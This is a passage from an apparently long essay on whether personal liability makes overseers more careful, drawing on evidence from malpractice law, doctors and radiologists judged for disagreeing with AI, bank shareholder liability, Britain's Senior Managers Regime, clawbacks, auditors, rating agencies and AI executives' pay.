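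The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. After a closure, about 13 per cent of local service members who needed inpatient care moved out of military hospitals. The intensity of service members' treatment rose by 3 to 4 per cent relative to that of other patients. Only those who moved had gained the right to sue, so they would have needed roughly a quarter more care to raise the average that much. That is far above 5 per cent, which suggests that the closures changed more than the patients' legal rights.

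Even so, 5 per cent is much smaller than a survey figure of 93 per cent might suggest. The two numbers measure different things, since a doctor who orders one needless scan a month can truthfully say she practises defensive medicine. In 2014, Michael Rothberg and colleagues asked hospital doctors to rate how defensive their own recent orders were. The doctors called 28 per cent of them at least partly defensive, but the orders they considered wholly defensive made up only about 3 per cent of costs. Most defensive tests apparently have some medical purpose too.

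### Smaller penalties and higher standards

Many states have capped non-economic damages, which compensate for pain and suffering. A cap doesn't change a doctor's duties, but it can lower the damages for breaching them. If liability keeps patients safe, patients should suffer more harm after a state adopts a cap.

Currie and Macleod (2008), in *First Do No Harm?*, looked for this in records of millions of American births from 1989 to 2001. They examined both caps on damages and reforms of joint and several liability, the rule that lets a patient collect a whole award from any one responsible party. Under that rule, a patient could collect from a wealthy hospital for a mistake that was mostly the doctor's. Limiting each defendant's liability to their own share therefore tends to increase what the doctor has at stake, while a cap reduces it.

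Healthcare Economist's *Tort reform and birth outcomes* (2008) reports that the two reforms had opposite effects. Reforming joint and several liability reduced caesarean sections and complications, while damage caps increased the use of procedures and, in some versions of the analysis, complications. Doctors with more to lose operated less, the reverse of defensive medicine, apparently because an unnecessary operation is itself a risk. The effects were smaller in high-risk births, where doctors have less choice about whether to operate, which supports this explanation.

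Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?*, found no association between bad birth outcomes and either malpractice premiums or tort reforms. They suggest that liability may lead obstetricians to take more precautions than are worthwhile, but the same result would appear if liability had no effect on precautions.

Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, examined a broader set of outcomes: deaths from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes, hospital stays that good outpatient care could have prevented, injuries to mothers in childbirth, and cancer screening. After a state adopted a cap, the hospital measures changed by about 2 per cent or less, in no consistent direction. These results rule out a large effect of caps, but their margins of error allow for a modest deterioration of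 roughly 4 to 7 per cent, depending on the measure.

Their explanation is that if courts judge doctors by custom, doctors as a group set their own standard of care, and the law gives them little reason to exceed it. So a larger penalty for falling below ordinary practice won't improve it.

Some states used to judge doctors by local custom in malpractice cases and later switched to a national standard. In states with worse care than average, the switch raised what the law required of doctors. Deaths from selected conditions then fell by 7.6 per cent, injuries to mothers by 12.6 per cent and preventable delivery complications by about 40 per cent. In states with better care than average, the switch arguably lowered the requirement, but most measures did not get worse.

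Some of these improvements are suspiciously large, and the samples were small enough for luck to matter. A typical state had about 424 of the selected patients in a year, with a death rate of 8 per cent, so chance alone would often move the rate by more than a percentage point. A state that looks bad at the start partly through bad luck will tend to look better later even if its laws don't change. However, Frakes and Jena checked that the improvement began only after the legal change, and luck should also have made the good states look worse, which mostly didn't happen. In the published version, *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, Frakes and Jena (2016) say only that quality "may improve" when the law sets a higher standard.

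Doctors' habits changed in a similar way, which makes the direction of the result easier to believe. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, estimated that adopting a national standard closed 30 to 50 per cent of the gap between a state's use of various treatments and tests and the national average. Frakes and Jena suspect that the new standard may have worked partly because doctors learned from it what good practice was, so fear of being sued may not be the reason for the change.

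The strongest evidence that weaker liability harms patients comes from a later study, *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022). It found that preventable adverse events in hospitals, such as infections and surgical mishaps, became more common in states that adopted caps on damages between 2003 and 2005.

This conflicts less with Frakes and Jena than it seems to. Their hospital data stopped in 2005, just as the newer caps took effect, and they measured safety inside hospitals mainly through childbirth. They could have missed a modest increase in surgical mishaps among other patients.

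Hospitals may also respond to caps on malpractice awards when doctors don't. A large hospital often pays claims from its own funds, and it decides how many nurses to employ and which monitors to buy. An insured doctor has less reason to notice a cap. None of these studies separates hospitals' responses from doctors', but the pattern would fit the economic argument for making the organisation liable and letting it manage its staff.

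Liability can work through a whole profession, as it did in American anaesthesia. In the 1980s, high malpractice premiums led anaesthetists to study old claims, which recorded what had gone wrong. They found that many of the worst injuries came from breathing problems that nobody had noticed in time, and they adopted standards for monitoring patients. Deaths and premiums both fell, although better equipment introduced in the same years was partly responsible.

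*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of liability and quality published from 1990 to 2019. Some of the studies covered several kinds of outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Found no association | Found some evidence of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of obstetric care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
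| Other measures, such as safety indicators | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The reviewers concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. Counting studies this way gives a small, noisy study that found nothing the same weight as a large, precise one, so it can hide a modest benefit. An editorial published alongside the review, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), argued that combining subtle legal reforms with other measures of risk, such as premiums, may have biased the findings towards no effect. It also noted that doctors know little about the law and barely respond to real differences in their legal risk. If doctors fear lawsuits equally in states with and without caps on damages, comparing those states can't show how that fear affects care.

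Overall, the evidence gives little support to the idea that larger damages would make individual doctors more careful. There is more support for telling doctors what careful work involves and for making hospitals pay damages.

### When a doctor overrules an AI

A doctor who checks an AI's output also has to consider how a jury would judge her if she disagreed with it and was wrong. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four short stories in which an AI recommended standard or nonstandard care, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. The participants then judged whether the doctor was liable.

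Tobia and colleagues found that doctors who accepted an AI's recommendation of standard care faced less liability than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected a recommendation of nonstandard care and gave standard care instead got no similar protection. Dai and Singh's model took a different rule as current practice, under which a doctor who gives standard care is safe from liability whatever the AI advised. Jurors apparently regard the AI's recommendation as evidence of what a sensible doctor would have done.

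In many countries, judges rely on court-appointed experts and there is no jury. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) used a randomized trial across several legal systems to test whether the American pattern holds in such countries.

Radiologists have the most reason to worry about malpractice liability, because scans stay on file and anyone can re-examine them once the diagnosis is known. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warned that missing something an AI had correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI involved. The figures below come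 from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, by AZmed, which sells AI for radiology.

| What the AI did | Held the radiologist liable for the bleed | Held the radiologist liable for the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Each story had five versions, so at least 130 or so people probably read each version, and chance would rarely produce gaps this wide. In the story about the bleed, the gap disappeared when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, because the share who held the radiologist liable for overruling the AI fell from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent.

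These numbers give a radiologist reason to report a bleed more readily when the AI has flagged one. Suppose one missed bleed in ten leads to a trial, losing would cost her $100,000 in distress and reputation, and a needless follow-up scan costs her $500 in time and complaints. If the AI has flagged a bleed, ignoring a real one costs her 0.1 × 0.729 × $100,000, or $7,290 on average. Reporting a bleed costs her $500 only if there isn't one, so she should report it whenever she thinks its chance is at least 500/(500 + 7,290), or 6.4 per cent. If the AI has flagged nothing, missing a real bleed costs her $5,000 on average, so her threshold rises to 9.1 per cent.

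She therefore agrees with the AI more often, whether or not it flags a bleed. She forwards flags that she is 92 per cent sure are false, and most of those patients have scans they don't need. When the AI has flagged nothing, she loses 31 per cent less by missing a bleed, so she has less reason to search the rest of the image. Yet a hospital most needs her to find the bleeds that the AI has missed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* quotes a warning that biases like these give radiologists a reason not to disagree with AI.

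Agreeing with the AI is sometimes the right decision. Most of the bail judges in the earlier studies made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm, and a radiologist who dismisses the flags of a very accurate AI probably should have to explain why. But jurors see only cases in which the AI turned out to be right, because nobody sues a radiologist for correctly ignoring a false alarm. Telling jurors the AI's error rate partly corrects for this. But this information protects the radiologist less as the AI improves, because ignoring a flag is much harder to excuse when one flag in a hundred is wrong than when half of them are.

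How the radiologist works also matters to jurors. In a follow-up experiment using the same brain bleed, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist again concluded nothing was there. According to Radiology Business, 75 per cent of participants found her at fault if she had looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 per cent if she had looked at it twice. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment as building on the team's earlier result about disagreement.

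This looks like process accountability, and it could encourage radiologists to form their own view before they see the AI's. But a second look takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. A busy radiologist could also glance at the scan twice just to have two looks on record. De Chiara and colleagues' model predicts this when a court can verify that a check took place but not what the person found.

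It is unclear how closely real verdicts would follow these experiments. Between half and four-fifths of Bernstein's participants sided with the patient, while patients win only about a fifth of actual trials. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. The stories in the experiments also described an abnormality that the radiologist had plainly missed. The differences between the versions are more informative than the percentages. The experiments measured jurors' judgments, so any change in how radiologists read scans is a prediction. Doctors know little about malpractice law, so they may overestimate the danger of disagreeing with an AI or not think about it at all.

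Courts have more experience with ordinary software than with AI. Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care* describes how Michelle Mello and a co-author analysed more than 800 injury cases involving AI or conventional software, inside and outside medicine, to predict how courts would treat medical AI. David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, told Medical Economics (2025) that he expected litigation to rise gradually and state rulings to eventually become national standards. Until then, doctors can only guess how thoroughly a court will expect them to check an AI's work, and this uncertainty gives them a reason to order more tests.

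### From doctors to other overseers

The finding that applies most easily to people who oversee AI systems is that doctors can protect themselves from blame while others bear the burden. When a doctor orders a needless scan, an insurer pays for it and the patient has to undergo it. Similarly, when a bank's loan reviewer overrides a sound recommendation to avoid blame, her employer loses a customer and the applicant loses a loan. A larger personal stake is therefore likely to produce more of this caution in both jobs. The military study suggests that the added caution can be considerable and still do no measurable good.

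Doctors can find out more about their cases than many AI reviewers can. A family doctor can ask her patient about a symptom or remember how he looked last year, and she may learn within weeks whether she was right. The loan reviewer sees only what is in the file and never learns what became of the applicants she refused. A personal stake in the outcome can make a doctor gather more information because more is available to her. Radiologists are a closer match for AI reviewers, since they seldom meet the patient and they search hundreds of images for something rare. But they have trained for years to recognise what they are looking for, whereas a bank may have given its reviewer one course.

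The other large difference is the standard of care. A court can ask other radiologists how a competent one would have read a scan, but no profession has settled how long a reviewer should spend on a credit recommendation or which entries she must compare. If legislators made her liable, a court would have to rely on the bank's manual or judge her in hindsight. The manual may require very little, and being judged in hindsight would encourage her to refuse anyone who might default. Frakes and Jena's results suggest writing down what a proper check involves before raising the penalty for skipping it.

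Because they were insured, the doctors in these studies seldom paid damages themselves. Their weak response to caps on damages is therefore poor evidence of how people would respond if they stood to lose their own money.

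## Bankers, executives and auditors with personal exposure

Unlike insured doctors, many nineteenth-century American bankers paid for their own mistakes, sometimes with their family's money. They also ran organisations, so they are a closer match than doctors for an executive who is accountable for an AI system that other people operate and check.

### Bankers who could lose more than their shares

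From 1817 until 1933, shareholders in most American banks had double liability. If the bank failed, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 lost the share and had to pay the bank's creditors up to $100 more.

Suppose a banker owns all the shares of a small bank, and their face value and market value are both $100,000. He is considering an investment that is equally likely to gain $150,000 or lose $250,000. The bank's depositors bear any loss that he doesn't.

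| | Investment succeeds | Investment fails | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker with ordinary limited liability | +$150,000 | −$100,000 | +$25,000 |
| Banker with double liability | +$150,000 | −$200,000 | −$25,000 |
| Banker and depositors together | +$150,000 | −$250,000 | −$50,000 |

The shareholder makes the investment under limited liability but turns it down under double liability. The extra penalty only deters him, though, if he has another $100,000 that creditors can reach. Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller found in 1992 that the officials who wound up failed national banks collected only about half of what shareholders owed.

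In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied how much of a banker's household wealth creditors could reach. Under common law, a wife's money and other movable property became her husband's when they married, so his creditors could take it. In the nineteenth century, the New England states passed laws letting wives keep their property separate. A banker who married after such a law therefore had less to lose than a colleague who had married an equally rich woman before it.

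Between 1867 and 1880, banks whose managers had married after a law reduced the personal liability of newly married bankers borrowed more relative to their capital and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also took longer to admit losses, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Bankers who married later may have differed in other ways, such as being younger, but youth alone wouldn't explain why the effects were strongest among those whose liability had fallen the most. This is some of the best evidence that personal exposure makes people run an organisation more carefully, though these managers made the decisions themselves and risked their household property.

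Double liability also seems to have kept some banks out of serious trouble in the Great Depression. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks in six states with limited liability and six neighbouring states with double liability. The researchers matched the banks by size and paired areas under the same regional Federal Reserve bank. Banks with limited liability were 29 per cent more likely to get into serious trouble. To check whether local conditions explained the difference, the researchers also used nationally regulated banks, which had double liability in every state, and the difference remained.

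The 29 per cent figure depends partly on what counts as trouble. Limited-liability banks were 20 per cent more likely to close permanently and 69 per cent more likely to be taken over by another bank. Aldunate and colleagues treat a takeover as a failure. Takeovers were a common way to rescue a failing bank at the time, but some of the banks taken over may have been healthy.

It is also unclear whether managers' or depositors' behaviour made the difference. Shareholders owed the extra money only after a bank had failed, so it can't have prevented the failure. In 1928, limited-liability banks had not borrowed more or held less cash than the others. Their managers may still have made worse loans, or taken bigger risks after their first losses in the hope of recovering. Depositors may also have been quicker to withdraw money from a bank whose shareholders owed them nothing extra. To the extent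 that this happened, double liability worked by reassuring depositors, which AI companies don't have.

Earlier studies had mixed results. Aldunate and colleagues cite one in which limited-liability banks failed more often in normal times but less often in crises, and another that found no clear relationship between liability and failure in the Depression. Their own study has the advantage of following individual banks, while the other two used state or county totals.

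Double liability disappeared soon after 1933, partly because it fell on many shareholders who had no part in running their bank and who were billed just as the Depression was ruining them. Bank managers and directors typically owned a lot of shares, so they were liable too, but the rule didn't single them out from other shareholders.

Executives today often have a large stake in their company but no liability beyond it. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found in 2011 that banks whose chief executives' interests were closely aligned with those of shareholders did no better in the 2008 crisis, and may have done worse. Most of these executives kept their shares and lost a great deal of money. Some probably didn't see the danger, but the table suggests another reason: a risk can be attractive to shareholders and still be bad for everyone taken together. Some executives had also taken money out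 before their firms collapsed. Lucian Bebchuk and colleagues calculated that between 2000 and 2008, when both firms collapsed, the top five executives at Bear Stearns collected about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales, and the top five at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to penalise senior bankers, who could say that a committee had made the decision or that nobody had told them about the problem. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, insurers since 2018 and most other financial firms since 2019.

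Under the regime, a firm must get a regulator's approval before appointing someone to a top job and file a statement of that person's responsibilities. Below that level, the firm itself certifies each year that staff who could do serious harm are fit for their work. Basic conduct rules apply to nearly all staff.

A regulator can fine or ban a senior manager if the firm broke a rule in the part of the business she was responsible for and she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator has to prove that she didn't take those steps. The original plan put the burden of proof on managers, but Parliament dropped this before it applied. A separate offence, with a sentence of up to seven years, covers reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail.

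The rules also limit how far a firm can protect its managers from personal financial loss. A firm may not pay a fine that the Financial Conduct Authority imposes on one of its staff, or insure against such fines.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, evaluated the regime in 2020. About 95 per cent of the firms that answered its survey said the regime was improving individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own supervisor and had no comparable firms outside the regime to judge by. The clearer job descriptions may have helped by themselves. If two executives each believe the other is checking a system, writing down whose job it is can solve the problem without any fine.

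Regulators have penalised very few senior managers under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The case most relevant to AI involved Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of TSB. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers' records to a new computer system, which failed and locked many customers out of their accounts. The sister company that built the system had assured TSB that it was ready, and in 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 for not doing enough to check those assurances.

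An executive who buys an AI system from an outside developer is in much the same position. She can't inspect every output, but she can ask what the developer tested, whether the tests resemble her customers' cases and who will notice if the system starts to fail. Abarca's fine was small next to the £48.65 million that TSB paid, but the damage to his career may have hurt him more than the fine did. The small number of cases could mean that managers have become careful or, equally, that regulators find these cases hard to prove.

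In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed simplifying the regime, aiming to halve its administrative burden. The regulators wanted to give firms more time to seek approval for a temporary replacement and to remove duplicate certification. The Treasury proposed taking the certification rules out of legislation so that regulators could rewrite them more easily. The plan was to settle the regulators' changes in 2026 and leave the rest for legislation. The proposals kept the duty to take reasonable steps, which gives senior managers a personal reason to check.

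### Signed accounts and returned bonuses

American lawmakers had tried something similar after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its accounts personally. An executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can face ten years in prison, or 20 if the false certification was wilful.

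The threat proved hard to carry out. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face trial over such a certification. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005. It is much harder to prove that a chief executive knew the accounts were false than to prove that the accounts were false. Many executives responded to the act by having managers below them certify their own figures. This could lead each manager to examine her part of the accounts, or it could just add more signatures.

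In a 2008 study, Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that executives changed how they made profits look better after the act passed in 2002. They relied less on flattering estimates, such as assuming that nearly all customers would pay their bills. More often, they changed the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring next year's sales forward.

The second method is harder for an auditor to challenge and can do more damage. An estimate that flatters the accounts eventually has to be corrected, but cancelling a research project may mean that a product is never developed. In a survey of about 400 financial executives that John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal published in 2005, 80 per cent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising or maintenance to meet a profit target.

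The effect of certification is hard to isolate because the 2002 act also created a new regulator for auditors, and the scandals had frightened boards and investors. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues tried to isolate it by studying that summer, when the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the largest companies to certify their recent accounts under oath. Share prices moved in much the same way whether or not companies certified promptly. Investors may already have known which accounts to trust, or considered a signature weak evidence. Beverly Hirtle found that bank shares did rise when the banks' chief executives certified, perhaps because outsiders find a bank's accounts especially hard to judge.

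Studies of clawbacks found the same kind of shift. Lilian Chan and colleagues reported in 2012 that companies which voluntarily adopted a clawback had to correct their accounts less often afterwards. In 2015 they reported that these companies had switched from manipulating their accounts with flattering estimates to doing so with real business decisions, so total manipulation did not fall. Profits rose at first, then fell back after about three years. Companies that choose a clawback may differ from those that don't, but a rule that reaches only one kind of manipulation gives executives a reason to use the other.

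Since December 2023, listed American companies have had to adopt a policy for clawing back executives' bonuses. If a company corrects its accounts, it must recover any bonus that an executive received because of the error in the previous three years, even if the executive did nothing wrong, and it may not reimburse the executive. Only an accounting correction triggers recovery, so a company whose AI system injured thousands of people would not have to recover any pay under this rule if its accounts were right. The cover of an American annual report now has a box to tick if a correction required the company to consider recovering pay, and Microsoft (2026) left it blank.

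An AI company could write a wider clawback, but it would have to define the trigger. If executives had to repay a bonus whenever the company reported more than ten serious incidents, they could keep the bonus by preventing incidents or by defining "serious" more narrowly.

A laboratory experiment at the Bank of England suggests that such rules can also fail when bonuses are hard to earn. Qun Harris and colleagues had about 250 people choose between safer and riskier projects under different pay schemes. People took fewer risks when they could lose a bonus after a bad result. But the effect weakened when they had to hit a demanding target or beat other participants to earn a bonus, presumably because a safe choice would have earned them nothing. Executives racing a competitor to release a model are under similar pressure.

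### Naming the audit partner

Executives sign a company's accounts, and an outside audit firm gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. The company usually chooses and pays the audit firm, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Several countries have tried to offset this by requiring the partner in charge of the audit to sign the opinion in her own name. If she approves bad accounts, her reputation suffers as well as her firm's.

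British law has required the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report in their own name for financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li found in 2013 that audits improved afterwards. Companies' accounts contained fewer suspicious estimates, fewer companies only just met a profit target, and auditors objected to accounts more often. Audit fees also rose, possibly because partners were doing more work or wanted compensation for the added risk.

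In 2017, the United States began requiring audit firms to name the partner who led each audit. Lauren Cunningham and colleagues (2019) compared affected companies with several groups of unaffected ones and found no consistent improvement in audits or change in fees.

The results may differ partly because the first British accounts under the new rule covered the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to object to a company's accounts. A British partner also signs the opinion, while an American partner's firm files her name on a form that anyone can look up online. Signing may make a partner think harder about what she is approving. British partners may also have had more room to improve. By 2017 American partners already faced inspections by the regulator that Sarbanes-Oxley had created and a serious risk of lawsuits, so publishing their names added little pressure.

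But the timing of the British rule could explain much of the gap by itself. In 2014, Allen Blay and colleagues studied a signature requirement in the Netherlands and found no improvement, so the British result is the exception among the three.

Removing auditors' personal exposure has not had a consistent effect either. Partners in British audit firms used to risk their homes and savings if a client's investors sued. Firms could later convert to a form of partnership that protects partners' personal assets, and in 2012 Clive Lennox and Bing Li found no sign that audits got worse after firms converted. In China, Michael Firth and colleagues found that auditors whose partners had unlimited liability were more likely to object to a client's accounts than auditors in limited companies. The auditors with unlimited liability may have been better at finding problems or just quicker to object.

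### Liability and false warnings from rating agencies

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Before 2008 they gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later failed. American courts had often treated a rating as an opinion, which made agencies hard to sue. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 made them easier to sue and raised the penalties they could face.

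Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang (2015) found that rating agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act and issued more false warnings, meaning poor ratings for companies that did not later default. Bond and share prices also reacted less to downgrades than before, as if investors had learned less from them.

An agency that issues more warnings can make each one less reliable. Suppose 20 of 1,000 companies will default. If the agency warns about 50 companies and catches 12 of the defaults, 24 per cent of its warnings are right. If it becomes more cautious, warns about 120 and catches 15, it misses fewer defaults, but only 12.5 per cent of its warnings are right. An investor who sells after every warning is then more likely to be selling a sound bond.

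Dimitrov and colleagues found that the effects were stronger where the agencies had more reputation to protect. They conclude that the agencies were protecting themselves rather than producing more accurate ratings. The financial crisis makes this harder to establish, because agencies had reasons to become stricter after 2008 regardless of the law. Ed deHaan found in 2017 that corporate ratings had become more accurate after the crisis, although investors relied on them less. If he is right, the weaker reaction to downgrades may reflect lost trust in the agencies as well as poorer information. The two studies use different periods and measures, so the increase in false warnings could be real even if ratings improved in other respects.

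One immediate effect is much easier to attribute to the act. Rating agencies could now be sued as experts if a bond's official sales documents quoted their ratings, so they refused to let issuers quote them. New sales of some loan-backed bonds stopped because rules required those documents to include a rating. Within days the Securities and Exchange Commission suspended the requirement, and the agencies escaped the new liability.

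Firms that test AI models for dangerous abilities could respond in the same way. If a testing firm had to pay for every harm it failed to predict, it could protect itself by warning about almost every model, and developers would then learn little from its warnings. The firm could also refuse to test the most capable models, where its judgment would be most useful.

### How AI companies pay their executives

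No leading AI developer seems to have published a formula that ties executives' pay to the safety of its models. Most of these executives' wealth depends on their company's share price.

*Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, a Reuters story published by KSL before the company's stock market listing, describes the pay disclosed in its filing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, received $18 million in 2025, and his sister Daniela, the president, $16.4 million, mostly in shares and options. Their salaries doubled to $1.4 million each in July 2026. The board also promised them more shares, partly on condition that they stay and partly on conditions linked to the listing, for which Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November. Neither kind of condition that KSL mentions depends on how safe the models are.

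KSL reports that the 2025 pay of Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, which owns Google, was $10.9 million by the usual measure, but $213.9 million by one that includes changes in the value of shares he had not yet received. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has promised Elon Musk extra shares if the company reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and puts a million people on Mars.

Shares on this scale make an ordinary bonus almost irrelevant. Suppose an executive owns $10 billion of her company's shares. Releasing a model before it is fully tested would raise their value by 1 per cent, or $100 million, but has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would make them worthless. That risk costs her $50 million on average, so she still gains from releasing early. A $1 million bonus for safety would not change this, and neither would a larger fine after the disaster if she had no other wealth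 to pay it with. Few people would risk everything they own on those terms, and most executives would care about the victims. But the financial incentive favours early release even if the disaster would do far more than $10 billion of harm.

The Amodeis and their co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their Anthropic shares to charity, so they personally keep less of any gain from releasing a model early and lose less if it goes wrong. The pledge makes little difference to their incentives if they care as much about the charities as about their own spending.

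Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a different safeguard. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and with its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust elects the majority of the board, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters through a share that carries no right to profits.

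The trustees don't gain from an early release, but they also lose no money if the company releases a dangerous model. Only conscience and reputation give them a reason to check. The trust therefore depends on choosing people with a strong conscience and a good reputation, and on giving them enough information to act.

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, doubts that a company's legal form matters much. She argues that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have quite different legal forms but all settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. Building AI is so expensive that each company depends on investors. Three companies are too few to show that legal form has no effect, especially as they compete and may be copying each other's choices. But if she is right about the pressure from investors, a small safety bonus would be a weak defence against it.

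### Microsoft's bonus for security

Microsoft has gone further than most technology companies in tying executive pay to security, though for cybersecurity and not for the safety of AI models. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's systems. A government review board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and that its security culture was inadequate. The company then announced that, from July 2024, one-third of the part of each top executive's bonus that rewards individual performance would depend on their work on security.

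This is a smaller share of total pay than it sounds. If an executive has a target bonus of $6 million and half of it rewards individual performance, a third of that half, or $1 million, depends on security. If she also receives $20 million in shares, that is less than 4 per cent of her pay.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures. He received a bonus of $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have earned. His total pay still rose by 63 per cent to $79.1 million, because his shares had become so valuable. He could easily do without the money, but by asking for the cut he showed other managers that he took the failures seriously.

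Nobody has shown whether the new bonus improved security. Any improvement might instead have come from a security programme that Microsoft began before the bonus, and to which it says it assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers. In July 2025, just after the scheme's first year, hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that an earlier fix hadn't completely closed. This doesn't prove that the scheme failed, because the flaw was in older software and attackers might have succeeded more often without the bonus. A fair test would need to compare Microsoft with similar companies over several years, using measures that its own executives don't choose.

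An AI company could copy the scheme by rewarding executives for how quickly they fix problems that outside testers find. Such problems are far more frequent than disasters, so even a modest bonus could affect what executives do each month. The scheme would work best if the testers chose what to test, because otherwise the company could keep them away from its weakest systems.

### Whether AI executives are personally liable

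The main AI laws, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, put their penalties on companies. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the RAISE Act is similar. An early version of another Californian bill, SB 1047, would have made a senior officer certify the company's compliance under penalty of perjury. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill in 2024, and the governor vetoed the amended bill.

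Executives can still be liable under laws that are not specific to AI, for example if they personally commit fraud. China's data protection law, which covers companies that train AI on personal data, lets regulators fine the managers responsible for a serious violation up to 1 million yuan and ban them from senior jobs. In 2022 regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan for its handling of personal data, and fined its chairman and its president 1 million yuan (about $150,000) each. That is a small fine for the founder of a company of Didi's size, but a ban could be a serious penalty.

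In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors and officers who made no good-faith attempt to monitor a company's central risks. Any damages go to the company, not to the people it hurt. Boeing shareholders brought such a case against the company's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The parties settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

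Britain's Senior Managers Regime comes closest to personal liability for overseeing AI, but it covers only finance. If a British bank's credit model wrongly refuses thousands of applicants, the regulator can ask which senior manager was responsible for the model and what she did to prevent the errors. The regime has no separate post for AI, so the responsible manager will often be the head of operations or the head of risk. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year how much assurance about AI it expects from senior managers. Until it does, a manager who gives her reviewers two and a quarter minutes for each file can't be sure whether a regulator would consider that reasonable.

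## Inspectors who depend on those they inspect

Banks fund the Financial Conduct Authority through compulsory fees and can't switch to a more lenient regulator, but they can replace a private auditor. Suppose a bank hires an auditor to test its credit-scoring model, and she finds that it often confuses applicants with similar names. Her contract is worth $200,000 in future profit, and a harsh report makes her 40 percentage points more likely to lose it, so reporting the fault costs her $80,000 on average. If she keeps quiet, there is a 5 per cent chance that someone discovers the fault and she loses $500,000 in damages and business, an average of $25,000. The potential loss from being found out is therefore too small to outweigh her financial incentive to please the bank.

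A legislator could respond by raising the penalty for a false report above $1.6 million, but the auditor may be unable to pay that much. The legislator could also let someone other than the bank choose the auditor. She would then lose nothing by being honest, so the existing penalty would be enough to make her report what she found.

An overseer is captured when she serves the interests of the party she oversees. That party may choose and pay her, control what she can see or publish, or be a likely future employer. Capture doesn't require a bribe, and she may sincerely believe she is being fair. Max Bazerman and colleagues argued in 2002 that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try. If they are right, penalties for dishonesty would do little to make audits impartial.

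### The price of silence

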